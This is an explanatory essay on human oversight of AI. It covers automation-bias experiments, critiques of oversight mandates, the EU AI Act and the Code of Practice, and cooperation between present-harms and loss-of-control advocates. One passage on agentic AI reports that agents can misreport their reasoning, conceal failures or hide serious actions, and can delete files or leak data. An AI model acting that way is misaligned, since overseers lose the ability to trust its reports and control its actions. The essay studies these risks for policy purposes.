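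The complaint has some basis in law, since Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't cover general-purpose models as such. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing partly that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. He also signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He therefore rejected a bill that loss-of-control advocates wanted partly on grounds that present-harms advocates might recognise. But he also worried about burdening the state's AI companies, so it would be unfair to put much of the blame for the veto on people campaigning against bias.

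### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction warnings make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 participants in the US, the second had 1,500 each in the US and UK, and the third had 4,800 in the US.

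Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines, which were real, in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated the risks by judging, depending on the study, whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

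As expected, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. A negative effect would support the distraction argument. The p-values, in brackets, are adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

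| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happened, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one result supports the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, though the result only just missed statistical significance. The effect is plausible, because almost any harm seems smaller next to human extinction. But it did not appear in the larger Study 3, whose estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way and is hard to reconcile with Study 2's fall of 0.42. If anything, the other results suggest that extinction headlines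 make people slightly more worried about AI in general.

Some readers drew too strong a conclusion from this. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

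The caution is sensible, because reading five headlines once is very different from hearing about extinction for three years. Rating scales also let people give both bias and extinction a nine, while a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliament with a fixed calendar has to set priorities. And the experiments don't test the claim about companies, because an executive can gain influence over ministers without changing public opinion.

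Warnings about extinction may not engage the public much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have failed to produce sustained mobilisation, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. That gives loss-of-control advocates a tactical reason to campaign on nearer harms. Present-harms advocates might welcome the help or wonder whether it would outlast a change in tactics.

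### Money and legislative time

The evidence on funding is encouraging but ends in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021, then $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after both letters, raising its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, and nobody knows what they would have given without the extinction debate. The debate may even have helped by creating interest in AI. These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding in 2023, but not a slower shift since then.

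On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses a few months after the extinction statement. Governors also kept signing such laws, including New York's rule on automated benefit decisions and Colorado's current act. Some politicians have resisted the extinction debate outright. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

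The clearest sign of a trade-off comes from international meetings and reports. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international summit, much as a climate summit concentrates on warming and leaves air pollution to others. Roytburg and Miller criticize the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 for focusing heavily on technical control and existential risk and largely neglecting bias and fairness. They say UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics has the reverse problem because it doesn't address long-term catastrophe.

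Extinction warnings have probably taken some time away from present harms in a few prominent places without stopping legislation on those harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, work to remove bias from training data might do little to reduce existential risk. A human oversight mandate involves less of a trade-off than most rules because it applies to systems already in use and the same clause can address both concerns. Support for a mandate is also a fair test of whether companies that warn about extinction are sincere, because they would have to give something up now.

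### How separate are the researchers?

A coalition needs people whom both sides trust. There seem to be few among researchers, since Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stay within safety or ethics. They searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Of the papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. Roytburg and Miller then mapped which authors had written papers together.

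Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is fragile and depends on a handful of people. In the co-authorship network they studied, the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 91%.

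Some of their other numbers make the divide look smaller. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% of authors still lay on 53% of the chains, so most of this concentration comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15% of pairs within ethics are connected that closely, so on this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists.

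The keywords are a problem for anyone interested in oversight because they count "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control" as ethics but "scalable oversight" as safety. Two researchers could study the same case handler's ability to correct the same system and be placed in different camps because they used different terms. The divide is real, but part of it may be a difference in vocabulary.

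Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that 95.4% of papers don't engage with the other side and that only 32 out of more than 3,500 confront it outright. Most of these researchers seem to be ignoring each other, which is probably easier for a coalition to fix than hostility.

### Safety research on present systems

Another reply to the distraction argument is that much AI safety research already deals with existing systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that closed in November 2023, and sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers systems that fail when their data is messy or unusual. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI would let people correct it and on AI that can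 rewrite its own code.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that tying AI safety too closely to existential risk could drive away researchers with other motives and lead people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures. This is good advice for a coalition, but their sample of papers exaggerates how much of the field is ordinary engineering. They searched for words such as "robust", which brings in many standard engineering papers, and left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on loss of control first appears.

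Research on present systems doesn't necessarily address present harms, either. A benefits tool could handle messy records well and still refuse one ethnic group too often, so research on noise would do little to help the people Bender and Hanna describe. Research on the second most common type in the review, lack of monitoring, is more useful to both sides. It includes methods for working out why a system produced a particular result, and case handlers need some way to recognise the bad recommendations they are supposed to override.

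## Does human oversight work well enough to defend?

The form of human oversight that most laws require usually does not work well enough to defend. People who supervise AI systems miss many of the systems' mistakes, and when they overrule a system they often make the outcome worse. They do better when mistakes are easy to see and when they have the time, knowledge and authority to act. A coalition would gain little by defending a duty that changes nothing, so its case for defending a law depends on the kind of oversight the law produces.

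### How oversight fails

Suppose the benefits system wrongly recommends refusing a claim. Human oversight corrects this error only if the case handler doubts the recommendation, finds time to check it, has the facts that show it is wrong, is free to overrule it, and still knows how to decide a claim without it.

Automation bias may keep the handler from ever doubting the recommendation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Members of the general public abandoned their own answer for an AI's wrong one in 9.0%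 of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. But these figures don't include people who miss a problem because the machine raises no alarm, such as a handler who never opens an unflagged file.

The evidence on automation bias is also more mixed than campaigners sometimes suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. That is encouraging, although experts in a study don't usually have a backlog of other cases.

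A handler with eighty files in a seven-hour day has about five minutes for each. Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people trust a machine more, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, suggests that the effect depends on the task. But a handler can't check documents they have no time to read, however much they trust the machine.

Giving human overseers more information can make their decisions worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. A handler given a plausible reason for refusing a claim might likewise stop looking further.

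Staff can have formal authority to overrule an algorithm but little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could officially overrule it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices, staff did have the power to intervene, but many processed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

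Overseers also lose skill gradually. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies this to AI laws, which rely on skills that people maintain by doing the work AI now does. A one-hour experiment can't measure this loss of skill, and an agency may not notice it until the system breaks down.

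### The case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on two controversial kinds of risk-assessment tool. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that a human must keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

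Green first argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Organizations can avoid rules about "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign everything, a loophole already seen in the GDPR. Giving people discretion to overrule the machine doesn't solve the problem either, because they are bad at telling when it is wrong. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrule tools that estimate a defendant's risk, but frequently to detain people the tool would release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

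None of the seven policies defined "meaningful" involvement. Colorado's 2026 act now does, which answers part of this complaint, but the rest is harder to answer. Policies usually expect a meaningful reviewer to have authority to override the system, to understand it and to consider all the evidence. Green finds that authority and explanations mostly fail to improve decisions, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

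The other claim is that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. A man had challenged the tool's use in his case, and the court upheld his sentence, partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because if the tool can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

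The evidence isn't all negative. Green cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff managed to override many of an algorithm's errors. And the conclusion is not that governments should remove the humans. Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify both the system and the oversight before it uses either:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm suits this decision at all. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate they became. For the rest, the agency considers how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.
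2. If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency shows that they can. Developers test it on ordinary people in a laboratory, then on practitioners, and the agency plans how it will monitor them afterwards.
3. The agency publishes all this, and the public or an elected body has to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council's approval before a department uses surveillance technology.

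Under this scheme, a trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion, mostly or entirely by itself. The accurate benefits AI described earlier might qualify, at least for claims that depend on fixed rules. Some due-process advocates would dislike this, but Green's approach is more honest than paying someone to approve decisions they can't judge.

### A test on hiring and lending

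The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, led one of the largest experiments on whether overseers stop discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. They then used the results to train AI systems to predict how well applicants would perform. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, while the "fair" systems used neither trait.

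In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries picked one of these applicants from each of twelve pairs. They earned more if the person they picked performed well. Gaudeul and colleagues randomly gave each professional no AI, a fair AI or a generic one, and told those with an AI whether it might lead them to discriminate.

| Condition | Professionals | Gender bias in choices | Nationality bias in choices |
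|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Towards women | Towards Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | Disappeared | Remained |
| Generic AI | 477 | Towards men | Towards Germans |

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet this weak influence was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men, which shows that an AI can spread its bias even when people don't follow it blindly.

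The pay may explain part of this. Following either AI would have earned most participants more than their own judgement did, so resisting the discriminatory one could cost them money. Real recruiters face similar pressure. In follow-up interviews with thirteen volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

The experiment was artificial, since nobody got a real job and each decision was worth only a few euros, but the participants also received a warning about discrimination that a real recruiter might never get. *BiasLab* (2026) found far more deference in another experiment. People advised by a racially biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. People followed the AI more closely in the second experiment than in the first, but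 in neither did they filter out its discrimination. The Commission's AI Act relies on human oversight, yet its own EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

### Who takes the blame

An overseer who fails to prevent a mistake may still be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology rather than the person.

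Elish's main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers mostly blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

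Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, and some overseers deserve a good deal of blame. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, according to the EDPS. But investigators also criticised Uber because its system did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention.

In the benefits office, the refusal letter might carry the handler's name, but few claimants would know who bought the system or set the caseload. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. A human oversight mandate that names a responsible person without giving them real control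 could put more of the blame on workers, so unions have reason to read the wording carefully.

### When AI works faster than people can check

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three standard models of oversight, in which a person approves each decision, monitors the system and steps in, or sets goals and reviews overall results. These models were designed for a system that sorts cases and hands its answer to a human, not an agent that searches files, writes code and sends emails by itself. If an agent takes 2,000 actions in an hour, a person spending ten seconds on each would need more than five hours to check them all.

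In practice, people stop checking carefully. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users who get repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the wider problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly goes wrong.

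*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of supervision with 36 people who used a coding agent to complete programming tasks. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt confident. Some did only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. The sample is small, but the result fits twelve earlier interviews with users, one of whom took little interest in an agent's work "unless it is not working".

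Experience may improve oversight a little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic that suggest experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They seem to move from approving every step to watching for problems, which is a sensible use of limited attention if the problems are visible.

Much of this is the same problem as at the Polish job centre, but at a higher speed. An organisation could slow the agent down, hire more reviewers, or require approval only for irreversible actions. But extra time doesn't help someone who can't tell good work from bad. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, studied people judging an AI they knew was usually but not always right, and concluded that giving such judges useful help is difficult. A second AI could help, as in the debate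 method, but the overseer then has to decide whether to trust that AI.

Unlike the benefits tool, agents can also mislead their overseers, which matters more to loss-of-control advocates. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of their own reasoning and produce reports that conceal failures. A handler who catches half of a benefits tool's random mistakes helps half of the people affected, but if an agent hides its most serious actions, an overseer could catch 99% of its mistakes and still miss the worst one. Mandates written for recommendations don't address this problem, and better working conditions for overseers would only partly solve it.

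### Can oversight be designed and tested?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of the criticism but treat it as a reason to specify what an overseer needs. They argue that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions, which are easy to apply to the benefits office:

- Causal power: the handler can change the outcome, and the override button isn't just decoration.
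- Epistemic access: they know enough about the claim and the system to recognise a risk and what to do about it.
- Self-control: they can make a decision and carry it out, which is hard if they are exhausted or too bored to concentrate.
- Fitting intentions: they want to prevent harm, and don't have a target that rewards them for closing files.

Sterz and colleagues think someone who meets the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) is morally responsible for the result. This is also a good test for a moral crumple zone, because an overseer who lacks any of the three shouldn't take the blame. But Sterz and colleagues are deliberately vague about how much of each condition is enough, and defining effective oversight doesn't show that a busy office can achieve it.

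The EDPS builds on these conditions and asks employers to give reviewers enough time, decent working conditions and protection from punishment when they override a system. It also wants systems to pass unclear cases to a person, for example when a claimant's records contradict each other. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the job should be motivating, since people rarely stay alert for long in a dull one.

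One promising technique is to have overseers make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's. Both Green and Sterz et al. cite evidence that this improves people's judgement, though users like it less. Practice on deliberately planted errors also seems to help. Ordinary experience may not be enough. In an experiment described in an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, people failed to learn over several rounds to ignore bad recommendations, even when they were told how the algorithm worked.

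The piece argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe, which suggests what to measure. An agency could mix 100 wrong refusals into a month's files and count how many its handlers reverse. If they reverse 30, most such mistakes are getting through. The agency would also need to count the correct decisions they reverse, because otherwise a handler who reversed every decision would get a perfect score.

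The AI Act currently sets no standard for how many mistakes an overseer must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that it divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the provider and the deployer. This is a practical problem because the provider designs the screen and the deploying agency sets the workload, so each can blame the other when handlers approve everything. Some legal scholars would guard against incompetent or badly motivated overseers with group decisions, limited terms and published reasons.

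Green would object that some systems would be unjustified even with perfect human oversight. A person who corrected every false match would make police facial recognition more accurate without making mass surveillance any more acceptable. That accuracy would also make the technology harder to oppose, so groups such as EDRi that want to ban these uses have good reason to worry.

### Shared criticism, different remedies

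Researchers on both sides criticize token oversight, based on their own evidence. Margaret Mitchell, who objected to the 2023 pause letter because it neglected present harms, now warns with Ghosh and Passi that agents could delete files, leak private data and exploit software vulnerabilities. They also warn that careless approvals could become training data for later systems, a problem they connect to alignment. The Singapore Consensus, which sets priorities for safety research, discusses approval fatigue as a core weakness of oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers automation bias in medical diagnosis, which is both a present harm and a safety problem.

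This agreement is politically risky because a company that wants fewer rules could cite the same studies to argue that oversight mandates are pointless. Green rejects that conclusion, and the evidence doesn't support it, since it shows what goes wrong when overseers lack time, power or visible signs of error. Both groups could more easily defend a rule that an organisation must prove its overseers can catch mistakes before it relies on them.

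The two sides may disagree about what to do when the overseers fail that test. Many present-harms advocates would want the agency to stop using the system. Some loss-of-control researchers would rather give the overseer a second AI to help check the first, but that is unlikely to reassure a civil-rights group that distrusts the benefits tool.

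## Did the two sides work together on the EU AI Act?

Present-harms and loss-of-control advocates worked together on one part of the EU AI Act, the rules for general-purpose AI. People from both sides sometimes signed the same text, but more often they made similar demands separately. They hardly ever campaigned together for human oversight, probably because the European Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, already included an oversight duty for high-risk systems.

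But that draft classified systems as high-risk based on their use, which left a large gap for models that can do almost anything and so have no particular use. The company behind such a model would have had very few duties, while a small firm that turned it into a benefits tool would have had many.

In December 2022 the member states agreed that developers of general-purpose AI should have some duties after all. But a developer could avoid them if its instructions told customers not to use the system for anything high-risk and it had no good reason to expect misuse.

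### A joint brief in April 2023

*Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) argued that the Act must cover general purpose AI and that developers shouldn't be able to escape responsibility with a disclaimer. Its leaders came mostly from groups focused on present harms, including Gebru's institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the AI Now Institute. AI Now announced more than fifty signatories.

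Some of those signatories came from the side worried about loss of control. Dan Hendrycks signed a month before his Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk. David Krueger, who later co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", also signed, as did six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI and four from The Future Society, a think tank that works on the governance of advanced AI. Other signatories included staff at Access Now and EPIC, and Ben Green, a critic of human oversight policies.

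This happened only weeks after Gebru and her co-authors had attacked the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. AlgorithmWatch, a German-Swiss group that investigates automated decisions, endorsed the brief in a statement that also called warnings about AI ending humanity a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, described systems getting out of control as one of several "extremely unrealistic risks", but he and Hendrycks both signed the brief.

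Both sides could easily sign the document because it doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. They could agree that large developers should be responsible for their models without accepting each other's predictions about AI. The cooperation was also mostly between individuals. Staff from safety organisations signed, but the nine institutions that signed were all present-harms groups or academic and civic bodies.

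### The same demands, three months later

The Future of Life Institute wasn't on that list, but it soon asked for much the same. In July 2023 it published *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) for the trilogue, the final negotiations between the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states. Risto Uuk later co-wrote the reply to the distraction argument. The table compares the paper with the earlier text.

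| | Gebru and colleagues, April 2023 | Brakel and Uuk, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems the Act should cover | Any model that people can adapt to several high-risk uses, including dull statistical ones | All general-purpose systems, including ones that can plan and act |
| Who should carry the duties | Developers from data collection onwards, plus the businesses that use their models | Mainly developers, with some duties for deployers |
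| Disclaimers against high-risk use | Should not remove responsibility | Delete the clause that allows them |
| Testing | Broad scrutiny before release, without relying on narrow benchmarks | Certification by accredited outside auditors before release |
| Harms they cite | Hate speech, bias, leaked personal data, unequal access to services | Discrimination, disinformation, chemical, biological and cyber weapons, failures of alignment |
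| Human oversight | No demand | A job for deployers |

The strongest agreement is about responsibility. Both texts argue that the developer chose the data and the design, and that downstream firms can't inspect or repair either. If a model learned from its training data to associate certain surnames with fraud, the supplier of a benefits tool built on it may never find out, and the case handler who is supposed to notice bad recommendations is even less likely to.

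Brakel and Uuk's reasons overlap with the brief's more than the usual picture of the two camps suggests. They wrote that general-purpose AI already tends to amplify discrimination and marginalise disadvantaged communities before they discussed weapons. They also wanted the Act's definition of a significant risk to include harm to "society as a whole", because some systems do more damage in aggregate than to any one person. Gebru and colleagues had likewise asked lawmakers to consider effects on whole populations.

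The differences are smaller but could have mattered. Gebru and colleagues wanted a definition broad enough to cover complicated statistical models that allocate welfare benefits. Brakel and Uuk wanted one that covered only "the most disruptive systems", so an unremarkable but harmful benefits model might have fallen outside it. Brakel and Uuk also wanted developers to check who their customers were and how they were using the model, a demand that isn't in the April brief.

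Brakel and Uuk relied heavily on auditors, who would test a model against a range of benchmarks before certifying it. Gebru and colleagues warned that no stable standard of evaluation existed and that a narrow one could become a box-ticking exercise. They noted that a facial-recognition system can score well overall but much worse for racial minorities. The two positions are compatible if auditors use broad tests, but a company would prefer the cheapest tests that satisfied the law.

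Neither text calls for a human overseer at the model level. Brakel and Uuk thought deployers were best placed to provide human oversight, since they know what they are using the system for. They also proposed requiring general-purpose systems to keep logs, and deployers to tell the developer if they suspended a system because of a risk. If staff in twenty benefits offices each noticed a few odd refusals, no single office would see much of a pattern, but the developer could. Brakel and Uuk argued that risks to society usually emerge gradually and may only be detected through this kind of monitoring.

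### The fight over foundation models

By November 2023 negotiators were close to a deal that included binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Then France, Germany and Italy objected. They preferred to let developers follow codes of conduct, and the talks reached a deadlock on 10 November, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, accepted that moving the rules out of the main text might break the deadlock. He added that "delegating is not the desired scenario", according to Mangin's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

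Advocates on both sides protested within days of each other, mostly on their own:

- Agnès Callamard of Amnesty International accused the three governments of bowing to the technology industry. In Amnesty International's *EU*, her reasons are the effects of AI on surveillance, policing, borders and welfare, and she asks for a ban on facial recognition as well as an end to the delay.
- The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that models could give people instructions for malware, weapons and pathogens. It also argues that biased training data leads to discriminatory results whatever a product developer does, which is close to what Gebru and colleagues had argued in April.
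- Control AI, a campaign group on the loss-of-control side, objected that developers can't predict what these models will be able to do. In Control AI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, it adds that an exemption would have left small businesses liable for the models' faults.
- A group of experts wrote to the three leaders on 26 November in AI4People's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, quotes their concern that companies regulating themselves "may prioritise their profits over public safety and ethical concerns".

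Control AI also paid for a poll that suggested voters agreed. YouGov surveyed about 4,400 adults in France, Germany, Spain and Italy, according to Control AI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023). Davies reports that more than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models, and that more than 80% wanted the companies that make AI models to be liable for damage. These majorities are large, though the results deserve some caution because a campaign group commissioned the poll.

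Control AI counts defeating the exemption among its achievements. Many others also opposed the exemption, including the Parliament's negotiators, and nobody can say how much any one campaign contributed.

The two sides also signed at least one joint letter. In it, Avaaz, an online campaign organisation, asked negotiators to keep compulsory assessments of how high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights, and not to treat voluntary codes as sufficient regulation of general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute signed the letter alongside the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory (which investigates lobbying) and a federation of public-service unions.

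This is better evidence of a coalition than the April brief, because organisations signed it. It also combined the demand for rights assessments, which would apply to uses such as deciding benefit claims, with the demand about codes, which concerned the models. The Future of Life Institute endorsed both.

### The letter on police AI

The two sides didn't cooperate on everything. On 8 December 2023, as negotiators argued over the last details, 70 organisations and 34 individuals sent them a letter, which appears in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023). The signatories objected to predictive policing, mass biometric surveillance, AI "lie-detectors", a blanket exemption for national security, and letting companies export systems that the EU had banned at home.

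The signatories include Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, EPIC and the research institute Data & Society, but no loss-of-control group. The Future of Life Institute, Control AI, the Center for AI Safety and The Future Society did not sign, and neither did the safety researchers who signed the April brief.

Groups that didn't sign the letter didn't necessarily oppose it. It went out during what was meant to be the last negotiation, so its organisers may have asked only groups they already worked with. Some non-signatories may also have thought they had nothing useful to say about policing.

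Still, rights groups most needed support on this subject, because governments were pushing for the exemptions. The signatories considered predictive policing discriminatory and "lie-detectors" discredited, so any group that joined them would have had to support bans rather than better oversight.

### Two tracks in the final Act

Negotiators reached a deal that night that kept the binding rules for models. The resulting law requires human oversight for high-risk uses. Separately, it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce "systemic risks", including loss of control.

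The Act presumes that a model belongs on the second track if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for instance because it has a great many users. The developer of any model on this track must test it, deal with its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The Act treats uses and models separately because it was first designed to regulate uses, and lawmakers added models later. Each side can therefore defend its own part of the Act without the other's help. A due-process campaigner could keep the oversight duty for benefits offices intact even if the rules on models disappeared, and a safety campaigner could keep those rules without the oversight duty.

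But the division is only partial, because the Act's definition of systemic risk covers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Rights groups therefore had a stake in the second track too, and they soon had to defend it.

### The Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how a developer should assess systemic risks, which the Act doesn't spell out. A company that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the law. Independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with close to 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society.

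The ranking of risks changed a good deal along the way.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | On the main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation | On the main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| AI that automates AI research | On the main list | Not a compulsory risk of its own | A possible cause of loss of control |
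| Large-scale discrimination | On the main list | Optional | Developers must consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |
| Privacy and other rights | Developers could add them | Optional | Developers must consider them, then decide whether they are systemic |

Discrimination at first ranked alongside loss of control on the list of risks, but the list still had critics. Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, warned in *EU AI Act* that risks with better recent evidence could end up short of resources.

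The third draft made the dispute much sharper. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) noted that discrimination had moved from the compulsory list to the optional one, alongside privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to democracy. Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser, and the other two were taking part in drafting the Code. Laura Lazaro Cabrera, of the digital-rights group CDT Europe, told Euronews (2025) that the draft "confirms what many of us had feared". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) and the politicians who had negotiated the Act also objected.

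Both sides of the argument had a legal case. The drafters read the Act as requiring a systemic risk to come from a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under that reading, a model that can help design a pathogen poses a systemic risk, but one that prefers male job applicants may not, because much weaker models do that too.

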